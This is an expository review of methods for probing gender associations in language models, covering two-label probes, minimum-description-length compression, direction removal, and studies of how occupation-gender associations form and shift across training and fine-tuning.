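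The labels can refer to different things. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) probed RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with two kinds of label. For biographies, the label was the gender of the person described. For job words in test sentences with masked pronouns, it was the job's stereotypical gender according to US labour statistics. A probe can succeed on ordinary biographies by detecting "she", which is not a bias. To succeed on the job words, it has to find something that stereotypically female jobs have in common. But those labels don't record how skewed each job is, since a job with 55 percent women gets the same label as one with 95 percent.

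### What accuracy means

A probe's accuracy is the share of examples that it labels correctly. With equal numbers of female and male examples, guessing gives 50 percent.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little. Hidden states often contain thousands of numbers, and with that many, a flat boundary can separate 20 words into almost any two groups, including random ones. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, suspected this problem when their linear classifier scored highly on BERT's hidden states. They stopped its training early so that differences between layers and models would show.

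A probe tested on new sentences can still rely on having memorised that "nurse" is female if the same words appeared in training. Orgad and colleagues therefore ordered their data so that they always tested the probe on jobs that were absent from its training data.

Voita and Titov (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* how misleading accuracy can be. They trained probes on ELMo to identify parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. On the lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7 percent for the real tags and 96.3 percent for the random ones.

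A single accuracy figure can also hide a difference between the classes. An accuracy of 90 percent could mean that recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, is 90 percent for both genders, or 98 percent for one and 82 percent for the other. Klein and colleagues found clear overall separation in their Dutch BERT, but recall was higher for male words than for female words.

### Scoring the effort of extraction

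Voita and Titov proposed minimum description length (MDL) probing, which measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, she needs few bits.

Without any learning, each of $n$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the uniform code, and with two genders it costs one bit per label. In the online code, Alice divides the labels into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_S$ and sends the first block, a small one, at that price. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

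$$L_{\text{online}}=|B_1|\log_2 K+\sum_{k=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j\mid h_j)}$$

Here $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $y_j$ is the label of example $j$, $h_j$ is its hidden state, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_k$. Encoding a label takes 0.07 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.95, and 4.3 bits if the probe gave it 0.05. Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The two codes gave similar results.

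The usual summary is the compression ratio:

$$C=\frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

In an invented example, 100 words are labelled female or male. The first 10 labels take 10 bits to encode. The probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 20 words, which takes 6.4 bits, and 0.95 for each of the last 70, which takes 5.2. The total is 21.6 bits, so the compression is 100/21.6, or about 4.6. If the probe had learned nothing useful from the first 10 words, the next 20 labels would have taken 20 bits and the compression would have been 2.8, even with equally good predictions for the last 70.

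Papers differ in which way round they write this ratio. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) and *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, both put the uniform code length in the numerator, so a higher number means that the property is easier to extract. Voita and Titov's results follow the same convention. The uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits to send about 950,000 tags from 45 classes, and their online code for the lowest layer took 173,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 30, close to the 29.5 that they report. Orgad and colleagues also treat higher compression as easier extraction.

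Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, instead define compression as the online code length divided by the uniform code length. Yet they report a value of 23.08 for the final layer of BERT-large and interpret higher values as more gender information. Under their formula, 23.08 would mean that the probe's code was 23 times as long as a code that uses no learning. The formula must be inverted, and their layer-by-layer comparisons make sense only if it is. With the usual ratio of uniform to online code length, 23.08 means about 0.04 bits per label, which is nearly perfect prediction.

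Compression scores still need a baseline for comparison. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment with biographies, compression was 10.12 for pretrained RoBERTa and 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights. A version they fine-tuned to predict occupations had 4.12, less than the random one. The biographies normally contain names and pronouns, and traces of these words probably remain even in an untrained network's representations.

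The probe did much worse on the job words, with compression of 0.96 for pretrained RoBERTa and 0.83 for the random version. A value below 1 means that the probe's predictions were worse than giving both labels equal probability, which can happen when it is confident and wrong. In pretrained RoBERTa, a linear probe trained on some jobs could not usefully predict the stereotypical gender of others. Compression rose to 1.98 after the model was fine-tuned to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The small number of jobs makes this a hard test, so the result doesn't show that the pretrained model had no such associations, but it does show that a probe's success on biographies is weak evidence about occupation words.

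The compression ratio falls when labels become harder to predict. This can happen because jobs spread out across the middle of the axis, but also because the hidden states are noisy or contain little about gender, so compression does not measure grading either. The method is meant for comparing how easily probes can extract a property, and it is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

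### Two jobs with the same label

An invented example shows what a two-label probe discards. Suppose female group terms are at +1 on a gender axis and male ones at −1, and the probe's logit is six times the position. The probe gives "woman" a female probability of 0.998 and "man" 0.002, so it classifies the group terms perfectly. One job is at 0.9 and another at 0.1. The table shows what happens to these jobs if a debiasing method halves both positions, or if the researcher instead moves the zero point 0.2 toward the female end.

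| Case | Position from zero | Logit | Female probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly female job | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.996 | female |
| Weakly female job | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.65 | female |
| Strong job, position halved | 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.94 | female |
| Weak job, position halved | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.57 | female |
| Strong job, zero point moved | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.985 | female |
| Weak job, zero point moved | −0.10 | −0.6 | 0.35 | male |

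Two jobs can both be labeled female even when they are far apart on the gender scale. Halving their positions removes half of the association but changes neither the labels nor the probe's accuracy. Moving the zero point past the weaker job relabels it male, even though the language model hasn't changed.

The composition of the training set can shift the zero point unintentionally. If the set has two male examples for every female one, logistic regression normally lowers every word's logit by about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to reflect the higher share of men. The weaker job's logit would then fall from 0.6 to −0.09, changing its label from female to male.

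Probabilities are better than labels but distort distances. A job at 0.6 would have a female probability of 0.973, only two percentage points below a job at 0.9. Between positions of 0.1 and −0.2, an equal step, the probability drops from 0.65 to 0.23. A list of probabilities can therefore look like two clusters with a few jobs in between, even if the jobs are evenly spaced, as the logits would show.

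Retraining the probe can also hide a change. If a debiasing method moves both the group terms and the jobs halfway to zero, a new probe can double its weights and return the same probabilities. To measure the change, researchers have to keep the original probe or compare positions in the original units.

### Why removing one direction does not remove gender

If a single direction contained all the information about gender, no probe could recover gender after that direction was deleted. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this with the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased by setting the gender projection of neutral words to zero. They also tested a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one number that users can drop.

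Gonen and Goldberg (2019) excluded words that are gendered by definition, then took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the remaining words, according to the original vectors. An algorithm sorted these 1,000 words into two clusters without any gender labels. In word2vec, the clusters matched the words' original lean with 99.9 percent accuracy before debiasing and 92.5 percent after. The match was 85.6 percent for GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to reduce gender bias.

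In another test, they trained an SVM with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 88.9 percent accurate on the debiased word2vec vectors and 98.3 percent accurate on the originals. Debiasing had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg selected the words in the two clean clusters from the extremes of a vocabulary of about 26,000, so the clusters are not evidence that associations are binary. Their test on a full list of professions is more informative about grading. They counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. After debiasing, this count still correlated with the profession's original projection at 0.61, down from 0.75. Debiasing therefore left traces of how strongly professions had leaned male or female, not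 only of which way they had leaned.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction that the classifier uses. For a single direction $w$, the operation is:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

After this step, $w\cdot h'=0$ for every word, so the classifier gives every word the same score. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from what remains, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers fail to predict gender.

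Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most female-leaning words, the 7,500 most male-leaning words and 7,500 words close to zero on the he/she direction. A linear SVM initially separated the female and male words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0 percent. They expected this because the method is designed to defeat only linear classifiers. Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the gender lean of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

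They also compared ten rounds of their method with the removal of ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as she/he and woman/man. A linear classifier was 54.4 percent accurate after the learned directions were removed and 80.7 percent accurate after the hand-picked ones were. An axis built from such pairs therefore misses much of what distinguishes stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones. But the researchers made all the labels in this experiment by dividing a single he/she projection into three classes. The classifiers only had to predict the class, so they did not need to preserve differences between words within it.

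Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) casts doubt on this count. It removed only one direction, the line between the average female and average male vectors. Linear classifiers then predicted gender about as badly as after 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and the rest of the space changed less.

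The direction that separates two groups most cleanly may not be the one along which their averages differ most. Suppose that female words average (3, 1) and male words (−3, −1), with a wide spread in the first number and hardly any in the second. A classifier can separate the words perfectly using the second number. Removing the second number leaves a difference of six between the averages in the first, so another classifier can still do well. Removing the direction (3, 1) instead puts both averages at zero in a single step. The number of rounds of removal a method needs therefore depends partly on how it chooses directions.

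One well-chosen axis may therefore contain most of the gender information that linear probes can use. This fits An and colleagues' finding that a name's projection on one axis often predicted gender about as well as the full hidden state did. There could still be more gender information in nonlinear patterns or in a word's neighbours.

Fabien Roger tested whether the direction found by a gender classifier affects a transformer's predictions. He first used a classifier that distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women, based on GPT-2's hidden states halfway through its 48 layers. After he removed the classifier's direction, a new classifier was still 90 percent accurate, down from 95, and GPT-2's output hardly changed. Roger then tried an adversarial method, which trains a projection to remove gender information while training a classifier to detect what remains. Removing the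 direction found this way cut accuracy to about 50 percent and had a much larger effect on the output, which sometimes contained "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

In follow-up experiments, mainly on the larger model GPT-J, Roger used pairs of prompts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Instead of deleting the component along a direction $d$ of length one, Roger replaced it in one prompt with the component from the other:

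$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{his}}+\big((h_{\text{her}}-h_{\text{his}})\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If $d$ contains all the gender information that the model uses, swapping gender along $d$ should change the output after "his" to the output after "her". Classifier directions mostly failed this test in GPT-J but worked better in GPT-2. The adversarial method and a method that searched directly for the direction with the most successful swaps did relatively well. Their directions also worked to some extent on French sentences, though the training data was English.

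These experiments used a few sentence patterns, and Roger later became less confident in the direct search. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped, whereas removing the difference between averages still worked reasonably well. Deleting the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks, so a direction that controls the choice between "her" and "his" may be only part of what links "nurse" to women.

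### Gender that a probe finds but the output does not reflect

Van Koevering and Field's study of writing style, *It's How You Ask* (2026), gives a different example of the gap between what a probe can extract and what affects the output. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), and one with fewer. They also added an instruction to sign off with one of the most common female or male names in the 1990 US census.

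Logistic regression probes trained on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states, averaged over each prompt, identified the writing style with an accuracy of up to 0.988 and the gender of the name with up to 0.717, both at layer 5. Prompts with more of the stylistic features associated with women consistently led to less formal responses with shorter words. The gender of the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the responses or on their use of hedges and similar features.

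Van Koevering and Field infer that the model represents the gender of the name but does not use it when writing. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they seem to have compared results from two different models. They probed Llama, but they note that results are from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, and they mention no other model for the test of sign-off names. The figure of 0.717 is also hard to interpret, since averaging over a long prompt dilutes the effect of a single name.

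The email study's output measures were also about style. A name could affect which job a model attributes to a person, as it did in An and colleagues' experiments with biographies, without changing the length or formality of an email. The email study is a good reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of harm, but it doesn't show that names have no influence on a model's gender associations.

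### The case for two labels

Two-label probes are quick to train, and researchers can run the same test on every layer of many models and compare the results, as long as the data and baselines match. They also suit the available data, such as US labour statistics. Van Koevering and Field use two categories because few studies measure differences in language use beyond women and men.

Two labels may be enough for words and people whose gender the text states as female or male. If researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes "aunt" from "uncle", or whether it registers the pronoun in "She is a plumber", they need only a correct label, and a graded score would add little.

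Evidence also suggests that these probes detect something relevant to behaviour. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using training data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model identified it correctly for women than for men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The balanced data reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, which suggested that the gender information was still there. When they retrained only the final classification layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

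In the pronoun task, compression accounted for 82 percent of the variance between fine-tuned models in a standard measure of biased performance, compared with 25 percent for a contextual version of WEAT. In occupation prediction, compression accounted for only 5 percent of the variance in the correlation described above, rising to 30 percent after retraining. Two-label probes can therefore indicate hidden bias, but they don't reliably predict its size.

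Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar mismatch between outputs and hidden states. In BERT-base, a debiasing method that increases dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) improved scores on three bias benchmarks. But a probe with only two labels detected a rise in the compression of gender information in the final layer, from 23.47 to 24.63.

The defence is weaker for occupation words. A job has no correct gender label, so an accuracy score compares the model with a stereotype or a workforce majority. The defence fails altogether for non-binary genders, because the probabilities of female and male always add up to one, so a person described as "genderqueer" would receive some mixture of the two. Orgad and colleagues call their binary variable a major limitation. Measures with a third category avoid the forced choice.

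### Better probes for a single gender axis

Researchers can train a probe on gendered terms with two labels and still publish the logit for each occupation, ideally with its spread across sentences. The logits would show whether occupations fill the range between the two extremes, and whether debiasing has shifted any occupation's logit even if no label has changed.

A probe's scores are less trustworthy for inputs unlike its training examples. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives an example from models that process both images and text. A probe trained on 200 images of people with visible gender reached 97 percent accuracy. The researchers then applied it to images of occupations in which gender was ambiguous and recorded the female probability as a continuous score. These scores correlated at only 0.52 with a second measure based on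 nearby representations. The probe had learned from obvious cues that the ambiguous images lacked. Similarly, a probe that accurately separates "woman" from "man" may not give a meaningful score for "librarian", so probes need testing on occupation words against an outside measure.

Gadhia and colleagues acknowledge that their 15 jobs may over-represent female-leaning occupations, because they chose the jobs partly from a preliminary test of the model. A test of whether gender associations are graded needs jobs from the whole range, including many near the middle, where a two-label probe is least informative.

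Calibration gives the scores a meaning outside the model. Researchers could take occupations with a known share of women and fit two numbers, $a$ and $c$, that convert a logit $s$ into a predicted share:

$$\hat{q}=\sigma(as+c)$$

They could then check the predictions on other occupations. If jobs with a predicted share of 70 percent have about 70 percent women, the scale is calibrated to the workforce. Crowdworkers' ratings would be a better target for measuring stereotypes. Calibration cannot fix a probe that ranks the jobs in the wrong order, because the formula preserves the order whenever $a$ is positive.

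Another option is to train the probe on graded targets, such as 0.55 for one job and 0.95 for another, instead of labeling both "female". Ravfogel and colleagues note that nullspace projection extends easily to linear regression, which predicts such numbers. However, a probe trained on workforce shares may pick up other features that vary with them, such as whether a job is in healthcare or construction. With thousands of inputs and perhaps 50 jobs, it could also fit the training data perfectly by accident. A more demanding test is to train the probe on group terms alone and then check whether its scores for jobs follow the workforce shares.

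Finally, researchers need to state where they put the zero point and why. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) places pairs such as "man" and "woman" in sentences about 44 professions, and adds versions with "person" or "individual". The average score of "The person works as a nurse" and similar sentences across all professions could serve as an empirical zero, although "person" may itself lean toward one gender. Reporting results for several plausible zero points would show which jobs change label. In the invented example, the job at 0.9 would be labeled female under any reasonable zero point, while the label of the job at 0.1 would depend on which one was chosen.

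## Training studies: how associations form and shift

To find out where a finished model's scores come from, researchers apply the same projections and probes to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This can show when occupation words start to lean toward one gender, and whether later training moves them all in the same direction or draws them closer together.

### An English model from its first epoch

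In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), researchers at the University of Amsterdam trained an LSTM language model on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. An LSTM, a kind of network common before transformers, reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained it for 40 epochs (passes through the text) and saved extra checkpoints in the first epoch because the model changes fastest then. They mostly measured the model's input vectors, which are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every context.

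The group terms quickly became separable by gender. A linear classifier trained on words from pairs such as "son" and "daughter" was about 85 percent accurate on other group terms by the end of the first epoch and about 93 percent after three. Much of the gender information ended up in a single number in each vector, which the researchers call the gender unit. At first a classifier using only this number did no better than guessing, but after about four epochs it was about 90 percent accurate.

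The gender unit mainly separated female words from other words, while the remaining numbers mainly separated male words from others. A low value on the gender unit is therefore only weak evidence that a word is male. The researchers connect this with earlier work in which language models treated male as the default and predicted a female word only after explicit evidence for it.

They then placed 54 occupation words on a gender axis fitted to 18 group terms. The jobs' average distance from zero grew fastest in the first half of the first epoch and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. Jobs therefore start close together and spread out, but the average doesn't show whether they fill the range or form two groups that move apart. They plotted only eight jobs over time, all chosen for their strong bias, so the plot leaves out jobs with weaker bias.

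An intermediate score may also mean that a word has appeared too few times in training, even if those examples are heavily gendered. "Nurse" leaned female earlier in training than "receptionist", although both ended up strongly female. The training text contains "nurse" 783 times and "receptionist" only 66 times. Early in the first epoch, a job's frequency predicted its score better than its co-occurrence with gendered words or the share of women in the job did. Rare job titles could have intermediate scores for the same reason, even in a finished model.

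The correlation between the scores and US labour statistics later rose to about 0.40 and stayed there. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 with vectors trained on 840 billion words of text, so the small training set may partly explain the lower figure. A correlation of 0.40 is little help in judging whether the associations are graded, since a score with only two values could easily produce it.

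The researchers also compared sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the same sentences about a man and about a woman. For each job, they measured how much closer the model's final hidden state for the job sentence was to that for the "man" version than to that for the "woman" version. At the end of training, these scores correlated at about 0.6 with the scores from the input vectors. The input vectors leaned heavily female overall but the sentence scores did not, so the two measures agreed more on the order of jobs than on the point where a job leans neither male nor female.

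### Explicit gender cues in a Dutch BERT

Klein and colleagues extended this approach to a transformer. They trained their Dutch BERT for 100 epochs on text from a collection of 508 books with about 26 million words. The original English BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, more than a hundred times as many, so the Dutch model is weak evidence of how larger models handle pronouns.

At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a linear support vector machine to the hidden states of about 10,000 occurrences of group terms such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother), and tested it only on words absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier's accuracy rose from chance to 68 percent after two epochs, and stayed just above 92 percent from about epoch 20. The language model's error at predicting missing words also dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20. The clean separation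 of gender may therefore be part of a general improvement in the model's Dutch.

Unlike in the LSTM, no single number dominated. The best of the 768 numbers in a hidden state alone gave about 77 percent accuracy, and removing it left the full classifier above 92 percent. Klein and colleagues take this as support for Ravfogel and colleagues' view that gender occupies many directions. But gender can be spread over many numbers and still lie along one direction, because a single direction can draw on all 768 numbers at once, just as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east.

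They also trained a classifier on each number separately. Recall for male words was high on many of the numbers, while recall for female words was high on only a few and below 10 percent on several. They conclude that female and male are not opposite poles of one dimension. However, some of the asymmetry may come from classifiers that learned nothing useful from their number. There were slightly more male examples than female ones (5,170 against 4,798), so such a classifier can label almost everything male, which would give high male recall and low female recall.

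The main experiment used 46 occupations in which women make up 3.2 to 92.9 percent of the Dutch workforce. Each has a female form, such as "verpleegster" (nurse), and an unmarked form, such as "verpleger", which is historically male but now serves as a general term. Klein and colleagues put both forms into test sentences such as "De vrouw is een verpleger" ("The woman is a nurse"). They counted a sentence as correct if the job word's projection was on the side that matched the subject's gender.

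Accuracy was 82.5 percent when the subject matched the stereotype and 43.7 percent when it didn't. For unmarked job words, it was 93 percent for men in mostly male jobs but only 9 percent for women in the same jobs. In mostly female jobs, it was 40 percent for men and 60 percent for women. These figures are easier to interpret as the share of job words that fell on the female side:

| Unmarked job words | Male subject | Female subject |
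|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female jobs | 60% | 60% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman barely changed which side the job word fell on. If the subject had no effect, the accuracies for men and women in the same jobs would add up to 100 percent. Here they add up to 102 and 100 percent, so the high accuracy for men in male jobs doesn't show that the model used the word "man".

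The female forms were on the female side in 97 percent of sentences about mostly female jobs and 83 percent of those about mostly male jobs. This is less surprising, because a word like "verpleegster" (female nurse) is explicitly female. The double meaning of "zij" ("she" or "they") can explain little of the result for unmarked forms, because it was one of about 25 female subjects and most of the others, such as "de moeder" (the mother), are unambiguous.

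The experiment doesn't show whether the associations are graded or two-valued, because the accuracy measure depends only on which side of zero a word's score falls. If "loodgieter" (plumber) scores far on the male side after "he" and barely on the male side after "she", the measure shows no change even though the pronoun has removed most of the male lean, whereas a tiny shift across zero would count as complete success.

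The position of zero is also uncertain. The classifier's boundary includes an intercept, but the formula for scoring job words leaves it out. If Klein and colleagues used the formula as written, zero on the job scale may not match the boundary between female and male group terms, and this offset could explain some of the apparent male default.

The gender of the person in the sentence may also lie along a different direction from the one that separates "father" from "mother". ELMo, for example, represented a person's gender partly separately from the job's stereotype. Klein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the direction they probed. Plotting each job's projection after male and female subjects against the share of women in the job would be much more informative. A small, similar movement for every job would suggest a graded effect, while jumps between two clusters would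 suggest a two-valued one.

### Shifting and compressing the scale

Later training can change a set of association scores in two ways that are easy to confuse. A shift moves every job by the same amount toward one gender, leaving the differences between jobs intact. Compression brings the jobs closer together, so the model distinguishes less between them. If $s$ is a job's score, with positive values meaning female, a simple description of both is:

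$$s_{\text{after}}=a+b\,s_{\text{before}}$$

The number $a$ shifts the scale, and $b$ stretches or compresses it. A pure shift has $b=1$, and compression has $b$ between 0 and 1. Jobs that don't fit the line have changed position relative to the others.

The following scores are invented. In the last column, each job's score moves halfway to +0.4, which combines compression with a move toward the female side ($a=0.2$, $b=0.5$).

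| Job | Before | Shifted by +0.3 | Halved toward zero | Halved toward +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Librarian | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Chef | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Engineer | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Carpenter | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Distance from nurse to carpenter | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jobs labelled female | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

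With only two labels, the number of female-leaning jobs rises from two to three after both the shift and the compression toward +0.4, although the shift leaves the stereotypes as strong as before and the compression halves them. Halving the scores toward zero doesn't change the number. A researcher who reports only this count would treat the second and fourth columns of scores as the same result and miss the change in the third.

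The researchers applied iterative nullspace projection, which removes one gender direction per round, to the LSTM's input vectors at the end of training. The first round shifted both female-leaning and male-leaning jobs toward the male end. It greatly reduced the female lean of jobs such as "nurse" and "librarian" but increased the male lean of jobs such as "mechanic" and "engineer". This was probably because the first direction consisted mostly of the gender unit, which mainly identifies female words. Further rounds reduced both leans.

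### Fine-tuning BERT

*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* provides a clear case of compression. The researchers chose 60 professions from US labour statistics: 20 with between 0.7 and 3.3 percent women, 20 with about half, and 20 with between 88.3 and 98.7 percent. They put these into five sentence templates with 18 person words or phrases, such as "he" and "my mother", and measured how much the profession changed the probability that BERT gave to the person word:

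$$A=\ln\frac{P(\text{person word}\mid\text{profession visible})}{P(\text{person word}\mid\text{profession hidden})}$$

A score of zero means that revealing the profession makes no difference. The comparison with a hidden profession matters because BERT may assign "he" a higher probability than "she" in a sentence whatever the job is.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on 4,454 Wikipedia passages in which they had swapped the gender of names and other words for people. The table shows the average score for female person words minus the average for male ones, calculated from their results.

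| Professions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | −0.99 | −0.08 |
| Balanced | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| Mostly female | +1.18 | +0.50 |

The distance between the mostly male and mostly female groups fell from 2.17 to 0.58, but the three groups stayed in the same order. A straight line fitted to the three groups gives $a\approx0.20$ and $b\approx0.26$, so fine-tuning compressed the scale to about a quarter of its length and moved it slightly toward women. A two-label count would show only that the balanced group had changed from male to female.

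The researchers did not compare this with fine-tuning on the original passages, so some of the compression might have come from further training on Wikipedia text rather than from swapping genders.

On average, the balanced professions fell between the mostly male and mostly female groups. Graded associations would produce this result, but so would a mixture of male-leaning and female-leaning jobs. Differences within the mostly female group are better evidence that associations are graded. Before fine-tuning, "nurse" and "secretary" had strong associations, while "dental hygienist" and "paralegal" had weak ones for both female and male words. Women hold at least 88 percent of each of these jobs, so the differences in association strength must partly reflect something other than the share of women, such as stereotypes or how often the words occur.

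The method failed in German. For all three groups, the average score was about 2.1 for female person words and between 1.3 and 1.5 for male ones. German job titles usually have a male and a female form, and the researchers matched the form to the person, as in "Meine Mutter" (my mother) with "Feuerwehrfrau" (female firefighter). The visible job title therefore showed the person's gender whatever the stereotype, so the scores mostly measured grammatical agreement. The researchers reported no German results after fine-tuning.

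Fine-tuning for other purposes can have a different effect. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on ten datasets and placed 320 profession words on a gender axis each time. They reported the average absolute cosine between the words and the axis, which ignores whether a word leans female or male. This average was 0.0509 in the pretrained model and higher after all ten fine-tunings, though they write that only eight raised it. The smallest increase, to 0.0519, came from question-answering data, and the largest, to 0.1271, came from data for guessing a writer's gender from replies to their posts.

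These increases could come from a shift or from stretching. Two jobs at −0.05 and +0.05 have an average absolute score of 0.05. That average rises to 0.10 if both scores double (stretching) or if both move 0.10 toward the female end (a shift). The word list also includes "actress", "dad" and "nun", which are gendered by definition. If fine-tuning separated these words more clearly, the average would rise even if the other professions' scores did not change.

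Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base to predict a person's occupation, out of 28 options, from their biography. Fine-tuning made the person's gender much harder to extract, especially from the final layers, where it had been easiest. In many cases, the compression ratio, which measures how easily gender can be extracted, fell below that of models that had started from random weights.

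Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the added classification layer rather than the hidden states. But that layer receives only the hidden states, so it can't favour one gender unless they contain some information about gender. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, retraining only the final layer brought back most of the bias that balanced training data had removed, which shows that the hidden states can retain enough of this information to produce bias.

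The stage of training at which developers intervene also seems to matter. Rewriting gendered words in the training data throughout pretraining reduced the compression ratio in BERT-large's final layer from 23.08 to 11.98, but doing so after pretraining reduced it only to 20.34. Even a ratio of 11.98 means about 0.08 bits per label, so a probe could still identify gender very easily. These results measure how well the models sort people in biographies by gender, not whether "nurse" and "carpenter" have moved closer together.

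### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

Researchers can't compare the associations in most large models' output with those in the training data, because developers don't release the data. OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the associations in its output with those in Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens (words and parts of words) it was trained on.

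Researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered terms in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8 percent.

Thaler and colleagues then gave the model prompts such as "On a typical day, the nurse" and collected its continuations. They also collected responses to prompts phrased as questions from two fine-tuned versions: OLMo 7B SFT, trained on example answers to instructions, and OLMo 7B Instruct, trained on both example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. The three models produced more than three million texts. The researchers kept only those whose gendered terms were all female or all male.

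The pretrained model's share of female texts closely followed Dolma's but was mostly lower, by about 7 percentage points in construction and 16 in farming, fishing and forestry. Fine-tuning reversed this, and the Instruct model's share was higher than Dolma's by 10 points in construction and 52 in the sciences.

The next table gives rough shares of female texts in three sectors, calculated from each sector's average distance from an even split. The last column gives the odds of a female text (the number of female texts per male text) after fine-tuning, divided by the odds before.

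| Sector | Pretrained OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B Instruct | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 7% | 27% | 5 |
| Life and social sciences | 22% | 81% | 15 |
| Healthcare support | 48% | 87% | 7 |

In the fine-tuned models, the share of women rose in all three sectors, but by different amounts. The gap between construction and healthcare support grew from about 41 to 60 percentage points. The sciences moved furthest, from near construction's share to near healthcare support's. Across all occupations, the fine-tuned models' shares had only a low to moderate correlation with those in Dolma, which also suggests that the shift was not uniform.

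Thaler and colleagues' main bias score measures distance from an even split but not direction, so it can hide a shift from one side to the other. In architecture and engineering, the share of female texts rose from roughly 12 to 70 percent, well past an even split. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.20 because the new share was closer to even.

In the instruction data, 61 percent of the gendered terms near job titles were male, so the data doesn't explain the increase in a simple way. It is still more balanced than Dolma, which may be why the SFT model moved toward women. In the answer pairs used to train the Instruct model, the preferred answers were also less skewed toward men than the rejected ones, so training may have pushed the model away from male terms. The different prompts are another possible cause, because a question may lead the model to write different characters than an unfinished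 sentence does.

### OLMo 3 after each training stage

Gadhia and colleagues followed the 7B version of OLMo 3 through four stages, starting with the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics.

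Their stories about workers of unstated gender in 15 occupations are half of a set of 19,200. The prompts for the other half stated the gender, so the researchers could compare how the models write about women and men. They could also check the second model's gender labels, which were correct for 90.5 percent of the stories in that half.

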